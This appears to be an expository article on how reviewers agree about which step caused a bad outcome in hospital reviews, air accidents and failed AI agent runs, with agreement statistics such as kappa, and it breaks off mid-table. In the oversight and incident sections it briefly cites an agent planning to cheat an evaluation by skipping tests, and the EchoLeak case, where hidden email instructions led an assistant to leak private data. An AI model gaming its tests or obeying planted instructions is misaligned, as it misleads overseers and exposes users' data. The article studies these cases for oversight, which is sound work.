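# Agreement among reviewers on which step caused a bad outcome

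## What reviewers are asked to decide

Retrospective review means going back over the record of something that ended badly to work out what went wrong. Hospitals do it after a patient is harmed, accident investigators do it after a crash, and developers now do it when an AI agent fails at its task. An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. The people who read the record are called reviewers, and AI models that read it are called model reviewers. They often have to name the step that caused the bad outcome. A step is one recorded action or decision, such as a prescription or a command that an agent typed. A run is the record of one attempt at a task, from the first step to the outcome.

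Reviewers who read the same record sometimes name different steps as the cause of a bad outcome. How often they agree, and whether they are right when they do, has long mattered to hospitals and airlines, and now also matters to anyone who plans to supervise AI agents by checking their work step by step.

### The kinds of review

In a case-note review, clinicians read the files of patients they have never met, usually so that researchers can estimate how often hospital care injures people. The standard protocol goes back to the Harvard Medical Practice Study of New York hospitals in 1984. *Design of a retrospective patient record study* (Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2007) describes a Dutch version. Nurses first search each file for any of 18 warning signs, such as an unexpected death or an unplanned return to the operating room. If a nurse finds one, two physicians of the same specialty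 read the file separately and fill in a form. They decide whether there was an adverse event, meaning an unintended injury that was caused by care rather than disease and led to disability, death or a longer stay. If the physicians disagree, they discuss the case, and a third reviewer decides if they still can't agree.

A root cause analysis starts from a single event. Behrhorst, Gale and Van (2025), in *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis*, describe it as a structured search for the direct causes of the event and for the weaknesses in the system that let it happen. The main American hospital accreditor has required one after serious incidents since 1997. *RCA2*, a widely used guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, recommends a team of four to six people. The team interviews staff who took part in the event but does not include them as members, because they may feel guilty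 or steer colleagues away from their own role. The hospital must not use the findings to punish anyone. If the team suspects a crime or a deliberately unsafe act, it hands the case to a separate process.

Much of the reviewers' work consists of repeatedly asking "why?" *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* (Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues, 2009) applied the PRISMA method to staff reports. In this method, the analyst writes the event at the top of a page and its direct causes underneath, then adds the causes of those causes, and continues until the objective information runs out. The resulting causal tree can have several root causes.

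Aircraft accident investigators do a similar task with far more evidence, such as flight recorders, wreckage, weather data, medical findings, simulator tests and information about the airline's management. The manual of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, separates the factual part of the report from the analysis and rules out blame as a purpose. A country may list "causes", "contributing factors" (conditions or actions that made the accident more likely or more severe) or both, ranked or unranked. If the evidence is too thin, investigators should state that the causes remain undetermined. Before publication, the investigating country sends a draft to the other countries entitled to take part. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, it should append any comments it rejects, so that the report also records disagreement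 between reviewers.

The newest kind of review is reading the log of a failed AI agent. Such a log can hold the agent's instructions, the web pages and other material the model received, its written reasoning, its actions and their results (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts read the logs of failed teams of agents. For each log, they named the agent at fault, the step where it went wrong and the reason, and they marked the answers they were unsure of. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), graduate students did a similar job on much longer logs, and were given the task, the full history and the outcome. In one of those logs, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the price of two nights. Later checks corrected a different budget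 error but not the hotel total. The reviewer had to trace the wrong total back through many steps that only carried it forward to the step where it began.

Like a physician reviewing a case file, a log reviewer cannot ask anyone what they were thinking. Zegers and colleagues warn that patient records are good for finding adverse events but poorly suited to finding their specific causes. Agent logs should be better for finding causes, because software can record every action, while a patient's file contains what busy staff wrote down. The agent's written reasoning also helps, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match how the model arrived at its action.

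### An invented example

The following case is invented. A man with chronic lung disease is recovering from a hip operation.

1. A doctor orders morphine through an infusion pump at "2 ml an hour". The hospital stocks two strengths, one ten times as concentrated as the other, and the order does not state which.
2. The ordering software accepts the order and gives no warning.
3. A pharmacist releases the stronger solution without phoning the doctor.
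4. The pump shows a high-dose alert. A nurse overrides it and starts the infusion.
5. Monitoring of the patient's breathing, due to begin at once, begins two hours late.

By then the man is barely breathing. The doctor had meant him to get the weaker solution. The man goes to intensive care, recovers, and leaves hospital a week later than planned.

### From harm to the responsible step

A reviewer of this case could be asked any of five questions. Each is harder than the one before because answering it requires something more, and most of what it requires is missing from the record.

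*Was there harm?* Reviewers can mostly answer this from the record, which shows events such as intensive care and an extra week in hospital. For an AI agent, the equivalent question is whether the task failed, and a test can often determine that. But if a patient gets worse after going home and never comes back, the hospital's file may not show it.

*Was there an error?* To answer this, the reviewer needs a standard for judging the conduct. The Dutch protocol uses the performance expected of an average practitioner or system. That standard is hard to apply to the nurse. If the pump gives the same alert for dozens of correct infusions a week and everyone on the ward overrides it, some reviewers would call the override an error and others would call it normal practice. With agents, the difficulty is often establishing the facts. When an agent comes back from a web search without the answer,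 the reviewer may have to visit the sites to learn whether the information was missing or the agent overlooked it.

Either harm or error can occur without the other. One example in Zegers and colleagues is a woman whose heart stopped after an allergic reaction to the dye in a heart scan. The care injured her, but staff had checked for earlier reactions and found none, so there was no error. In the invented case, the doctor's order would have been just as ambiguous if the pharmacist had happened to pick the weaker solution, but nobody would have been harmed.

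To decide whether the error caused the harm, the reviewer has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the error, which nobody saw. This is hard because hospital patients are already ill. A man with bad lungs might have had trouble on the correct dose too. The Dutch physicians score whether care or disease caused an injury from 1 (virtually no evidence that the care did it) to 6 (virtually certain), and a score of 4 or more counts as an adverse event. The form describes both 3 and 4 as close calls, so two physicians can hold almost the same opinion and still disagree about whether there was an adverse event.

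To decide whether anyone could have prevented the injury, reviewers consider what people could reasonably have done with the knowledge and means they had at the time. A phone call from the pharmacist would very likely have been enough. Prompt monitoring might have caught the man's slowing breathing, but only after the drug was in his body. The Dutch protocol scores preventability on a second six-point scale and treats error as part of the same question, since it counts an injury as preventable when it came from a failure to follow accepted practice.

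*Which step was responsible?* The reviewer must ask the causal question about every step and then choose one. The man would probably have been fine if the doctor had written the strength, the software had given a warning, the pharmacist had called, or the nurse had stopped at the alert. Two reviewers could agree on every fact and on all four earlier answers and still name different steps, because the record contains no rule for choosing among them. Several rules are in use, and they conflict. This question also has more possible answers than the earlier ones, which have a yes-or-no answer or a short scale. The logs in *LongRCA Bench* average 156 steps.

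This order of difficulty does not always hold. When an agent wipes a database with a single command, the responsible step may be the easiest thing in the log to find.

### Active failures and latent conditions

Some of the problems in the morphine case existed long before the doctor wrote anything. The usual terms for this come from the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) defines an active failure as an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or the system, usually with an immediate and short-lived effect. A latent condition is an existing weakness that results from decisions by designers, managers or the people who write procedures, though those decisions need not have been mistaken. It can lie dormant for years until it combines with an active failure.

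Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep moving. Harm gets through when the holes briefly line up. He criticises what he calls the person approach for stopping at the nearest unsafe act. At Chernobyl, the operators broke procedure and switched off safety systems, but a reviewer who stops there does not learn why they did so.

In the invented case, the doctor's order, the pharmacist's release, the nurse's override and the late monitoring are active failures, if they are errors at all. The latent conditions include the decision to stock two strengths and the software's lack of a check for a missing strength. A pump that alerts so often that nurses stop reading the alerts would be another. These conditions are hard to assign to a step. The software's gap left a trace at step 2, although it originated with whoever set up the program. The stocking decision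 appears nowhere in the patient's record, so a reviewer who may choose only from the recorded steps cannot choose it.

The accident model a reviewer starts from has a similar effect. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, a model's assumptions shape the procedure of an analysis and, through it, the results. Heinrich's domino model from the 1930s represented an accident as five falling dominoes, four of which mainly concerned the person, so an investigator using it will tend to identify a person as the cause.

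Ezell and colleagues apply this thinking to AI agents. "System factors" are built in beforehand through training, the developer's standing instructions, or the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. "Contextual factors" arise in a particular use, such as an unclear request or a web page containing hidden hostile text. "Cognitive errors" are visible flaws in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, decides and acts, though the term does not imply a human-like mind. Like active failures, these errors are closest to the harm.

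Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant and Microsoft then fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. The email was a contextual factor, and the lack of a filter that would have caught it was a system factor. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information alone whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as hostile and followed them anyway.

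### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether different reviewers give the same answer, and validity is whether that answer is right. If ten reviewers of the morphine case all name the nurse, their verdict is perfectly reliable, but it could still be invalid because all ten may share a habit of blaming whoever treated the patient last.

The dependence in the other direction is stricter. Suppose each case has exactly one correct step. When two reviewers name different steps, at most one of them can be right. If they differ in half of all cases, then even with every shared answer correct, the two together can average no more than 75% accuracy. In general, if they differ in a share *d* of cases, their average accuracy is at most 1 − *d*/2. Disagreement therefore puts a ceiling on validity, while agreement provides no floor. (If a case has two equally good answers the ceiling no longer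 holds, and some disagreement is harmless.)

Agreement is also much easier to measure than validity, because it requires a second reviewer and one of several statistics. To measure validity, we need an independent way of knowing the right answer. One way is to repeat the case with one step changed, which a hospital cannot do with the same patient but which is at least sometimes possible with a software agent.

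### What step-level oversight is for

Step-level oversight means supervising an AI agent by judging its individual steps as well as its final result, which can mislead on its own. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. A supervisor who saw only a passing score would have missed that plan.

Developers most often need to identify the step that caused a failure when they are debugging an agent. They run the agent on test tasks, find the part responsible for a failure, change it and run the tests again. Zhang, Yin and colleagues set out to automate the search for the responsible part because it takes so much skilled labour. A developer who picks the wrong step changes something that worked. Training can depend on the same judgment. If a developer rewards good steps and penalises bad ones, a misplaced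 label teaches the model to avoid a sound action and leaves the faulty one uncorrected.

Incident reports also depend on identifying the step that caused the failure. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are asked to report the chain of events behind a serious incident, along with a root cause analysis. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not yet described how to carry out such an analysis. The choice of step also largely determines who is held accountable, since the company that trained the model, the business that deployed it, the supplier of a tool and the user who typed the request may all have contributed to the same failure.

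These uses tolerate different amounts of error. A developer who blames the wrong step may lose only an afternoon, because the next test will show that the fault is still there. In training, scattered labeling mistakes may partly cancel out over many examples, but a mistake that most reviewers share will not. Accountability tolerates the least error because it usually depends on one verdict about one case.

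## Defining the responsible step

Two reviewers who name different steps may not disagree about the case at all, because they may be answering different questions. Researchers and investigators use at least six definitions of the responsible step. In the morphine case they give different answers:

| Definition | Responsible step in the morphine case |
|---|---|
| Any step without which the harm would not have happened | 1, 2, 3 and 4, perhaps also 5 |
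| The earliest decisive error | 1, the doctor's order |
| The point after which failure was inevitable | 4, the nurse's override, or 5 if prompt monitoring could still have prevented the harm |
| The origin, where the state first went wrong | 1, or 3 if an incomplete order does not count as wrong |
| The first visible sign | 4, the pump's alert |
| A ranked list of contributing factors | Several steps in order, possibly with the decision to stock two strengths |

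### Any step the harm depended on

Under the broadest definition, which lawyers call the "but for" test, a step is responsible if the harm would not have happened without it. In the morphine case, steps 1 to 4 all pass, and so does the decision to stock two strengths. Strictly, so does the hip operation, since without it the man would not have needed morphine. For this reason, most definitions are limited to steps that were mistakes.

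The test returns several causes because the harm happened only when several things went wrong together, and removing any one of them would have prevented it. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up, so every failed safeguard counts as a cause. A hospital with more safeguards will therefore find more causes when an accident does happen. Passing the test shows only that a step mattered. *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of failed coding agents, checked its labelled steps by correcting them, and notes that this does not prove a step was the only cause.

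The test can also return no cause at all. Suppose a second nurse had misread the chart and injected a large dose of morphine during the infusion, and either dose alone would have put the man in intensive care. Removing one dose would not have prevented the harm, so neither error passes the test, though the harm obviously had a cause. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) has the same problem in its definition of the decisive step for failed teams of agents. It collects every step whose correction alone would turn failure into success, and calls the earliest one decisive. When two errors are each enough to cause the failure, no step qualifies, so the definition gives no answer. A reviewer could test the two errors together, but the answer would then be a pair of steps.

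Double faults are common in agent logs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34 of 95 failed runs had a second, causally independent fault that also reached the failure. Not all of these would defeat the test, because the second fault may have been too weak to cause the failure by itself.

### The earliest decisive error

The best-known definition for agent logs comes from Who&When, the set of 184 annotated failures that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published. A decisive error is a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, and if a run contains several, the earliest is the responsible one. In slightly simplified notation:

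> Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0, and otherwise Δ(*i*, *t*) = 0
>
> *C*(*τ*) = { (*i*, *t*) : Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 }
>
> responsible pair = arg min *t*, over all (*i*, *t*) in *C*(*τ*)

Here *τ* (tau) is the run as it happened, *i* is an agent, and *t* is the step at which that agent made a mistake. *Z* is the outcome, 1 for failure and 0 for success. *τ*′ is the run as it would have gone if the agent had acted correctly at step *t*, with everything before *t* unchanged. Δ (delta) equals 1 when the real run failed and the corrected run would have succeeded. *C*(*τ*) is the set of all decisive errors in the run, and "arg min *t*" means the earliest error in that set. In the morphine case, the set contains the mistakes of the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse, and the doctor's comes first.

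Which step counts as decisive depends on what we assume happens after it is corrected. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assume that every later action is correct as well. Taken literally, this makes almost any mistake decisive. Suppose a clerk had misspelled the man's name on admission and someone had fixed it an hour later. If we correct the spelling and everyone acts correctly from then on, the man comes to no harm, so the clerk's slip becomes the earliest decisive error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they write that some mistakes do not lead to failure.

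*Who Broke the System?* avoids the problem by changing one action and letting the same agents continue as they otherwise would. The misspelling then no longer counts as responsible, because the doctor would still write the same order. But this version gives no answer for the double overdose. The Who&When version handles that case because it corrects the earlier error and everything after it, including the later error.

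The Who&When annotators could not apply the formula mechanically, because they had to pick the most serious mistake when several agents had made mistakes. Zhang, Yin and colleagues report that severity was sometimes subjective.

It is also debatable whether the earliest error should count as the responsible step. *HPFA* (2026), a method for finding errors in the reasoning of language models, treats later steps that could also have been repaired as consequences of the first one. This suits a wrong number that an agent copies forward, but it suits the nurse's override less well, because the nurse made a fresh decision with a warning on the screen. In *DeFA* (2026), a language model chooses among the candidate steps by comparing how directly each one explains the failure. In one example, an error spreads from step 12 to step 16 to step 19, and the model chooses step 16. A reviewer who applied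 the same criterion to the morphine case might well choose the nurse's override.

### The point of no return and the first visible sign

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. In their formula, this is the smallest *t* for which every feasible continuation of the run ends in failure. The doctor's order does not qualify, because the pharmacist or the nurse could still have stopped the overdose. The nurse's override qualifies unless prompt monitoring would have kept the man out of intensive care.

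A strict reading causes trouble here too, because an agent researching a question can usually search again until it submits its answer, so success remains possible almost to the end. In practice, Chen and colleagues look at who was supposed to catch the mistake. If one agent invents a fact and another is supposed to check facts, the responsible step is the one where the checker lets the fact through. The morphine case had more than one checker, since pharmacists are supposed to query unclear orders and nurses to heed alerts. A reviewer who follows the formula would have to choose the last missed check.

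In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use similar language but mean something else. They look for the "first unrecoverable failure", yet their instructions describe it as the earliest failure from which the agent *does not* recover. Nobody recovered from the doctor's order, although several people could have, so by those instructions step 1 is responsible, not step 4.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) separately marked three points in each of 1,184 failed runs of coding agents: the decisive error, the "lock-in" after which the agent never properly recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked the full log and made the final decision. In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed silently, and the agent took the lack of output as success. By step 6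 it was committed to building a website in the wrong folder, and the first error message came at step 23.

Across the runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first sign at about step 16. The choice of question doesn't always matter, since in 39% of runs the decisive error left no step for recovery before lock-in. A visible sign can also come before lock-in, as the pump's alert did.

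### The origin

The origin is the step where the state first went wrong, even if someone could still have corrected it afterward. The state is whatever the process carries forward, such as a patient's chart, the contents of an infusion bag or an agent's plan.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, find the origin by working backwards from a failed software test. The annotator asks which earlier decision led to each error, and stops when the preceding steps contain no error or are unrelated to the failure. In the morphine case, this method leads from the overdose back through the nurse and the pharmacist to the doctor. But late monitoring also let the overdose go unnoticed, and a reviewer who traces the failure through the monitoring may stop at step 5.

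Reviewers also need to know what counts as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of errors in the written reasoning of language models, marks the first step that commits to a false claim "rather than the step most responsible for the final answer". By that standard, the doctor's order might not count as an error, because "2 ml an hour" is incomplete but not false. The first error would then be the pharmacist's release of the stronger solution. In discussions during the study's pilot, the largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries out an idea without committing to it. Closer reading could not have settled this disagreement, because someone had to decide whether a tentative idea counts as an error.

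In November 2026, Wang and colleagues had the AI model Claude re-read 88 of the Who&When runs, without using the human labels, and mark the origin of each failure, defined as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. The origin came before the human-labelled step in 37 runs, by a median of three steps, was the same step in 40, and came later in 11. Where it was earlier, the agents' plan or list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the labelled step acted on it. Where it was later, the agents had in most cases repaired the labelled error, and a different one had caused the failure.

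Wang and colleagues consider an earlier origin compatible with the human label, because the two are meant to identify different things. This reading is generous to the labels, because if correcting the plan would have saved the run, the plan was the earliest decisive error, and the label marks too late a step even by the Who&When definition.

However, the comparison changes both the definition and the reader. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well Claude agrees with people who apply the same definition, so some of the 37 may be misreadings. Zhao and colleagues' three markers are better evidence that changing the definition alone can change the answer, because the same annotators placed all three.

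### Repairs, missed checks and faulty instructions

*LongRCA Bench* uses a version of the earliest decisive error with more detailed rules. The responsible step is the earliest recorded one that introduces a decisive error relevant to the failure, provided that nobody has repaired the error by the end of the run. The rules then cover the awkward cases:

- If an agent passes on a faulty instruction and the recipient carries it out faithfully, the responsible step is the instruction.
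- If the recipient departs from the instruction or adds a new error, the responsible step is the recipient's.
- If a checker misses an error, the responsible step is still the one that introduced it.
- The task itself can be at fault only if its instructions explicitly contradict the official test.

Excluding repaired errors can change which step is judged responsible. Barke and colleagues describe a Who&When run in which the coordinating agent got around the labelled failure by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent made up a file or its location.

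The travel-planning log with the misread prices shows how the rules work. The user wanted a three-day trip for at most $1,200. At step 72, a search returned prices for several places to stay without saying whether they were per night. The accommodation agent recorded five of them at steps 73 to 77, each as the price of two nights. The flat it later recommended appears at step 74, at "$317 for 2 nights". The planner built the budget on that figure. A checking agent approved the budget and later rechecked the lodging, but did not catch the error. The manager agent then corrected the allowance for food and activities from $357 to $257 but did not change the $317. The $317 was the price per night, so the lodging cost $634. With $596 for flights, the trip came to $1,230 before food.

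The human label is step 73. The planner only passed the error on and the checker only missed it, while the manager repaired something else. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the responsible step would be one of the missed checks, because the plan was still easy to fix until then. Two careful reviewers, each following a different benchmark's instructions, would therefore name different agents as well as different steps.

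Even under the LongRCA rules, the label is open to argument. Step 73 records a different flat from the one the agent chose. Correcting that record alone might have left the wrong price at step 74, so a reviewer applying a strict "but for" test could choose step 74. A reviewer could also choose step 72, because the search result gave no unit for its prices. The benchmark that supplied the task defines prices as nightly, but the agent could not have learned this from the search result. The automatic evaluator failed the plan for what it classed as commonsense failures and never ran the budget test, so the log doesn't show that the right price would have turned failure into success.

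### One cause or several

Requiring a single responsible step gives developers somewhere to start and lets researchers who compare fault-finding methods mark each answer right or wrong. With one labelled step per run, a method's score is the share of runs where it names that step. If any contributing step counted as correct, a method that listed half the log would rarely miss, so the scoring would also have to penalise long lists.

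*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have no single right answer as to which step was responsible. In its example, agents could approach a task by searching the web or by writing code. An analyst who expects them to search first may fault the decision to start with code, while one who finds code acceptable will look for a later mistake. Both have a coherent idea of how the run should have gone, and either correction might have led to success.

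This objection shows that the Who&When formula is incomplete. It compares the real run with one in which the agent acted correctly, but does not define the correct action. Reviewers have to decide that themselves, based on their own view of what a good run looks like. The rule of choosing the earliest error doesn't help, because the analysts disagree about whether the earlier step was an error.

In and colleagues therefore asked three experts to judge every step of 289 logs independently. For each step they considered a cause of the failure, the experts explained why and described what the agent should have done. The researchers then ranked the steps by how many experts had flagged them. If all three reviewers of the morphine case flagged the pharmacist, two flagged the nurse and one flagged the doctor, the pharmacist would rank first, the nurse second and the doctor third. This ranking measures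 agreement, not causal importance. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a compromise, which is to look for one responsible step when a failure has one cause and to score a ranking of candidates when it has several.

The argument of In and colleagues is sound, but their data cannot show how often it applies. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, only about one in six were flagged by all three. Some of the disagreements will reflect different ideas of a correct run, while others may reflect oversights or differences in how bad a step had to be before an expert flagged it. The experts' descriptions of what the agent should have done could help separate these cases. If two experts propose different corrections and each makes the run succeed when tried, both experts have found a real cause.

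### Choosing a definition by purpose

A developer who wants to repair an agent usually needs to find the origin or the earliest decisive error, because a fix further along leaves the source of the fault in place. But if the trouble began with a user's unclear request, which the developer cannot change, finding the missed check is more useful.

Someone supervising an agent while it works needs to know the first visible sign, which is the earliest cue to step in, and the point of no return, which is the deadline. Zhao and colleagues found a median of only one step between the decisive error and lock-in, so a supervisor who waits for an error message will often be too late.

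A single label per run is poorly suited to training. If a developer penalises only the doctor's order, the model learns nothing about overriding alerts. Judging each step would be better, whether or not that step decided the outcome.

Hospitals and accident investigators mostly want to prevent the next case, and a list of contributing factors is the most useful for that. The list can include latent conditions, such as the decision to stock two strengths of the same drug.

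Accountability depends on who had a duty and failed to meet it. Chen and colleagues' rule about checkers comes closer to this than the order of events does, but it still leads to only one person. In the morphine case, both the pharmacist and the nurse had a duty to check.

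## Measuring agreement between reviewers

Once reviewers use the same definition, any remaining disagreement is about the case itself. Researchers can measure it with several formulas, which can give very different results. In one example below, the same verdicts give 94% on one measure and 0.37 on another.

### Exact and near agreement

Exact agreement is the share of runs in which two reviewers name the same step. If they match in 50 of 100 runs, exact agreement is 50%.

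With three or more reviewers, "agreement" becomes ambiguous. Suppose two reviewers name step 7 and a third names step 9. The reviewers have a majority but are not unanimous, and only one of the three pairs agrees. Most statistics average over pairs, so this run would score one third. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) shows how such an average can hide one unusual reviewer. In its hypothetical example, five obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal, and the average pair agrees on 73% of them. One obstetrician calls 12 traces abnormal, while the others call between 6 and 9 abnormal. Without that obstetrician, the average rises to 88%.

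Some researchers also count answers a few steps apart as agreement. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang et al.) reports 40.3% exact agreement across 310 pairs of independent reviews, and 50.3% when answers up to five steps apart count as a match. This makes sense when a mistake spans neighbouring steps, like the hotel prices recorded at steps 73 to 77.

But the same tolerance is much easier to meet by chance in a short run. Two people picking steps at random would land within five steps of each other about 7% of the time in a 156-step run, 21% of the time in a 50-step run and 80% of the time in a 10-step run. The morphine case has only five steps, so any two answers would count as agreement, even if one reviewer blamed the doctor and the other blamed the late monitoring.

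### Correcting for chance

Kappa compares the agreement that reviewers reached with the agreement they would have reached by chance:

> κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far the observed agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

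Suppose two reviewers read the logs of 100 failed runs by a team of four agents. They name the same agent in 70 runs and the same step in 50. The question about the agent may not be easier to answer reliably, though, because the reviewers would also agree on the agent more often by chance. Each reviewer blames the web searcher in 60% of runs and divides the rest evenly among the other three agents. If each picked agents at random in those proportions, both would pick the searcher in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of runs and match on one of the other agents in another 3 × 0.133² ≈ 5%, for a total of 41%. For steps, suppose the choices are spread so widely that chance agreement is only 2%, as it would be with 50 equally likely steps.

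| | Same agent | Same step |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 70% | 50% |
| Chance agreement | 41% | 2% |
| Kappa | (0.70 − 0.41) / 0.59 ≈ 0.49 | (0.50 − 0.02) / 0.98 ≈ 0.49 |

Chance can explain the 20-point advantage of agreement on the agent over agreement on the step. Each step belongs to one agent, so reviewers who chose the same step in 50 runs must also have chosen the same agent. In the other 50 runs, where they disagreed about the step, they still matched on the agent 20 times, or 40%. Random draws would have produced about the same rate, so these matches don't suggest that the reviewers had any special insight into the agent.

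Coarse questions may be somewhat easier than fine ones, but part of the higher agreement on them usually comes from chance. In *LongRCA Bench*, for example, always guessing the most common role for each source of tasks would match the final label about 40% of the time.

Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's is for two reviewers and uses how often each reviewer gives each answer. Fleiss' allows more reviewers and uses how often each answer appears when everyone's answers are combined. Cohen's suits two people who review every case. Fleiss' is better when different reviewers from a large pool handle different cases, because no one reviewer's habits then apply to every case. The two usually give similar results; for one pair of the obstetricians, Cohen's kappa is 0.69 and Fleiss' is 0.68.

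Chance agreement is harder to define for steps, because step 12 in one run has nothing to do with step 12 in another. A program that calculates kappa from step numbers still treats them as the same answer. Reviewers also guess only among the steps that seem plausible. If a quick reading of a 50-step log narrows the choice to five, two people guessing among those five would agree 20% of the time, compared with 2% if they guessed among all 50. With 20% as the baseline, the kappa for steps in the example falls from 0.49 to about 0.38. Neither baseline is the true one, so exact agreement is the clearest main figure when reviewers name a step. A kappa reported with it is informative only if the researchers say what they counted as chance.

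### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

> α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of reviewers and with missing verdicts, which is useful when not everyone reads every log. If all disagreements count equally, its value is very close to that of Fleiss' kappa.

Researchers can also weight disagreements by size, so that naming steps 12 and 13 counts as a smaller disagreement than naming steps 12 and 90. With this weighting, alpha can be high even when reviewers never name the same step. Suppose two reviewers always name steps exactly ten apart, and the named steps vary across runs with a standard deviation of 50. The average squared distance between the reviewers' answers is 100, while for two randomly chosen answers it is about 5,000, so alpha is 1 − 100/5,000 = 0.98.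 This high score shows only that both reviewers can tell an early error in a short run from a late error in a long one. For named steps, it is safer to treat every disagreement alike.

### Flagging rare errors

Some reviewers label each step as faulty or not, instead of naming one faulty step. Most steps in most logs are not faulty, and this imbalance distorts nearly every agreement statistic.

Take one run of 100 steps. Each reviewer flags five steps, and they have two flags in common. That leaves three steps that only the first reviewer flagged, three that only the second flagged, and 92 that neither did. The usual measures give these results:

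| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement over all steps | 94% |
| Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa | 0.93 |
| Kappa with chance fixed at 50% (PABAK) | 0.88 |
| Positive agreement: shared flags as a share of each reviewer's flags | 40% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 |
| Steps both flagged, as a share of steps either flagged | 25% |

The 94% agreement comes almost entirely from uneventful steps that neither reviewer flagged. Two reviewers who each flagged five steps at random would agree on about 90.5% of steps and disagree on about 9.5%. Kappa is low because the actual reviewers disagreed on 6%, nearly two thirds of the disagreement expected by chance.

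*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which two examiners judged whether the left eyes of 60 dogs were healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because both passed nearly every eye and they agreed on failing only one. The researchers then altered the data so that the examiners agreed on passing 27 eyes and failing 26, with the seven disagreements unchanged. Agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

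Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. Critics call it the kappa paradox, and measures such as PABAK and AC1 were designed to avoid it. Others reply that cases are difficult to tell apart when nearly all are alike, and that a reliability statistic ought to reflect this difficulty. For flagged steps, the second view is more convincing. A developer wants to know whether another reviewer would flag the same errors, and 0.93 is misleading when the reviewers shared only two of their five flags each. Positive agreement measures this directly. Reports should also give kappa and the number of flags each reviewer used, since a reviewer who flags freely will match more of a colleague's flags by chance.

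Counting flags also makes a study look bigger than it is. A hundred runs of 50 steps give 5,000 flags, but flags within the same run are related, because one misunderstanding can spoil many steps. Kowalska and colleagues make the same point about the two eyes of the same dog. Treating related judgments as independent makes the margin of error too small.

Ordinary kappa assumes that each reviewer gives one answer per run, so it doesn't apply when reviewers can choose several agents or types of error. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) extends Fleiss' kappa to cover this case. The extended version counts two reviewers as agreeing when both leave out a category, just as when both choose it, so it has the same difficulty with rare categories.

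### Ratings

Reviewers who score a case on a scale, such as the Dutch six-point scale for whether care caused an injury, need a different statistic. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases:

> ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between reviewers + remaining variance)

The middle term in the denominator accounts for some reviewers being consistently harsher or more lenient than others. Some versions of the ICC leave it out. Suppose one physician scores three cases 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. They rank the cases identically, so the ICC without that term, called consistency, is a perfect 1. The ICC with it, called absolute agreement, is only 0.33. Under the Dutch rule that a score of 4 or more counts as an adverse event, the first physician found none and the second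 found two. Absolute agreement is the right choice whenever a cut-off turns the scores into decisions. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, because a consistency figure well above the absolute one is a sign that reviewers use the scale differently.

Like kappa, the ICC falls when cases are similar. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017), four physicians rated each of 480 deaths from 0 (not preventable) to 100 (completely preventable). About 80% of the ratings were zero. The reported ICC was 0.14 for a single physician and 0.68 for the average of four. Averages are more reliable than single ratings, but applying the standard formula for pooling reviewers to 0.14 gives only about 0.39, so the two published figures are inconsistent. The single-physician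 figure is the relevant one for judging how far to trust one reviewer.

The best choice of statistic depends on what the reviewers hand in:

| Verdict | Main figure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
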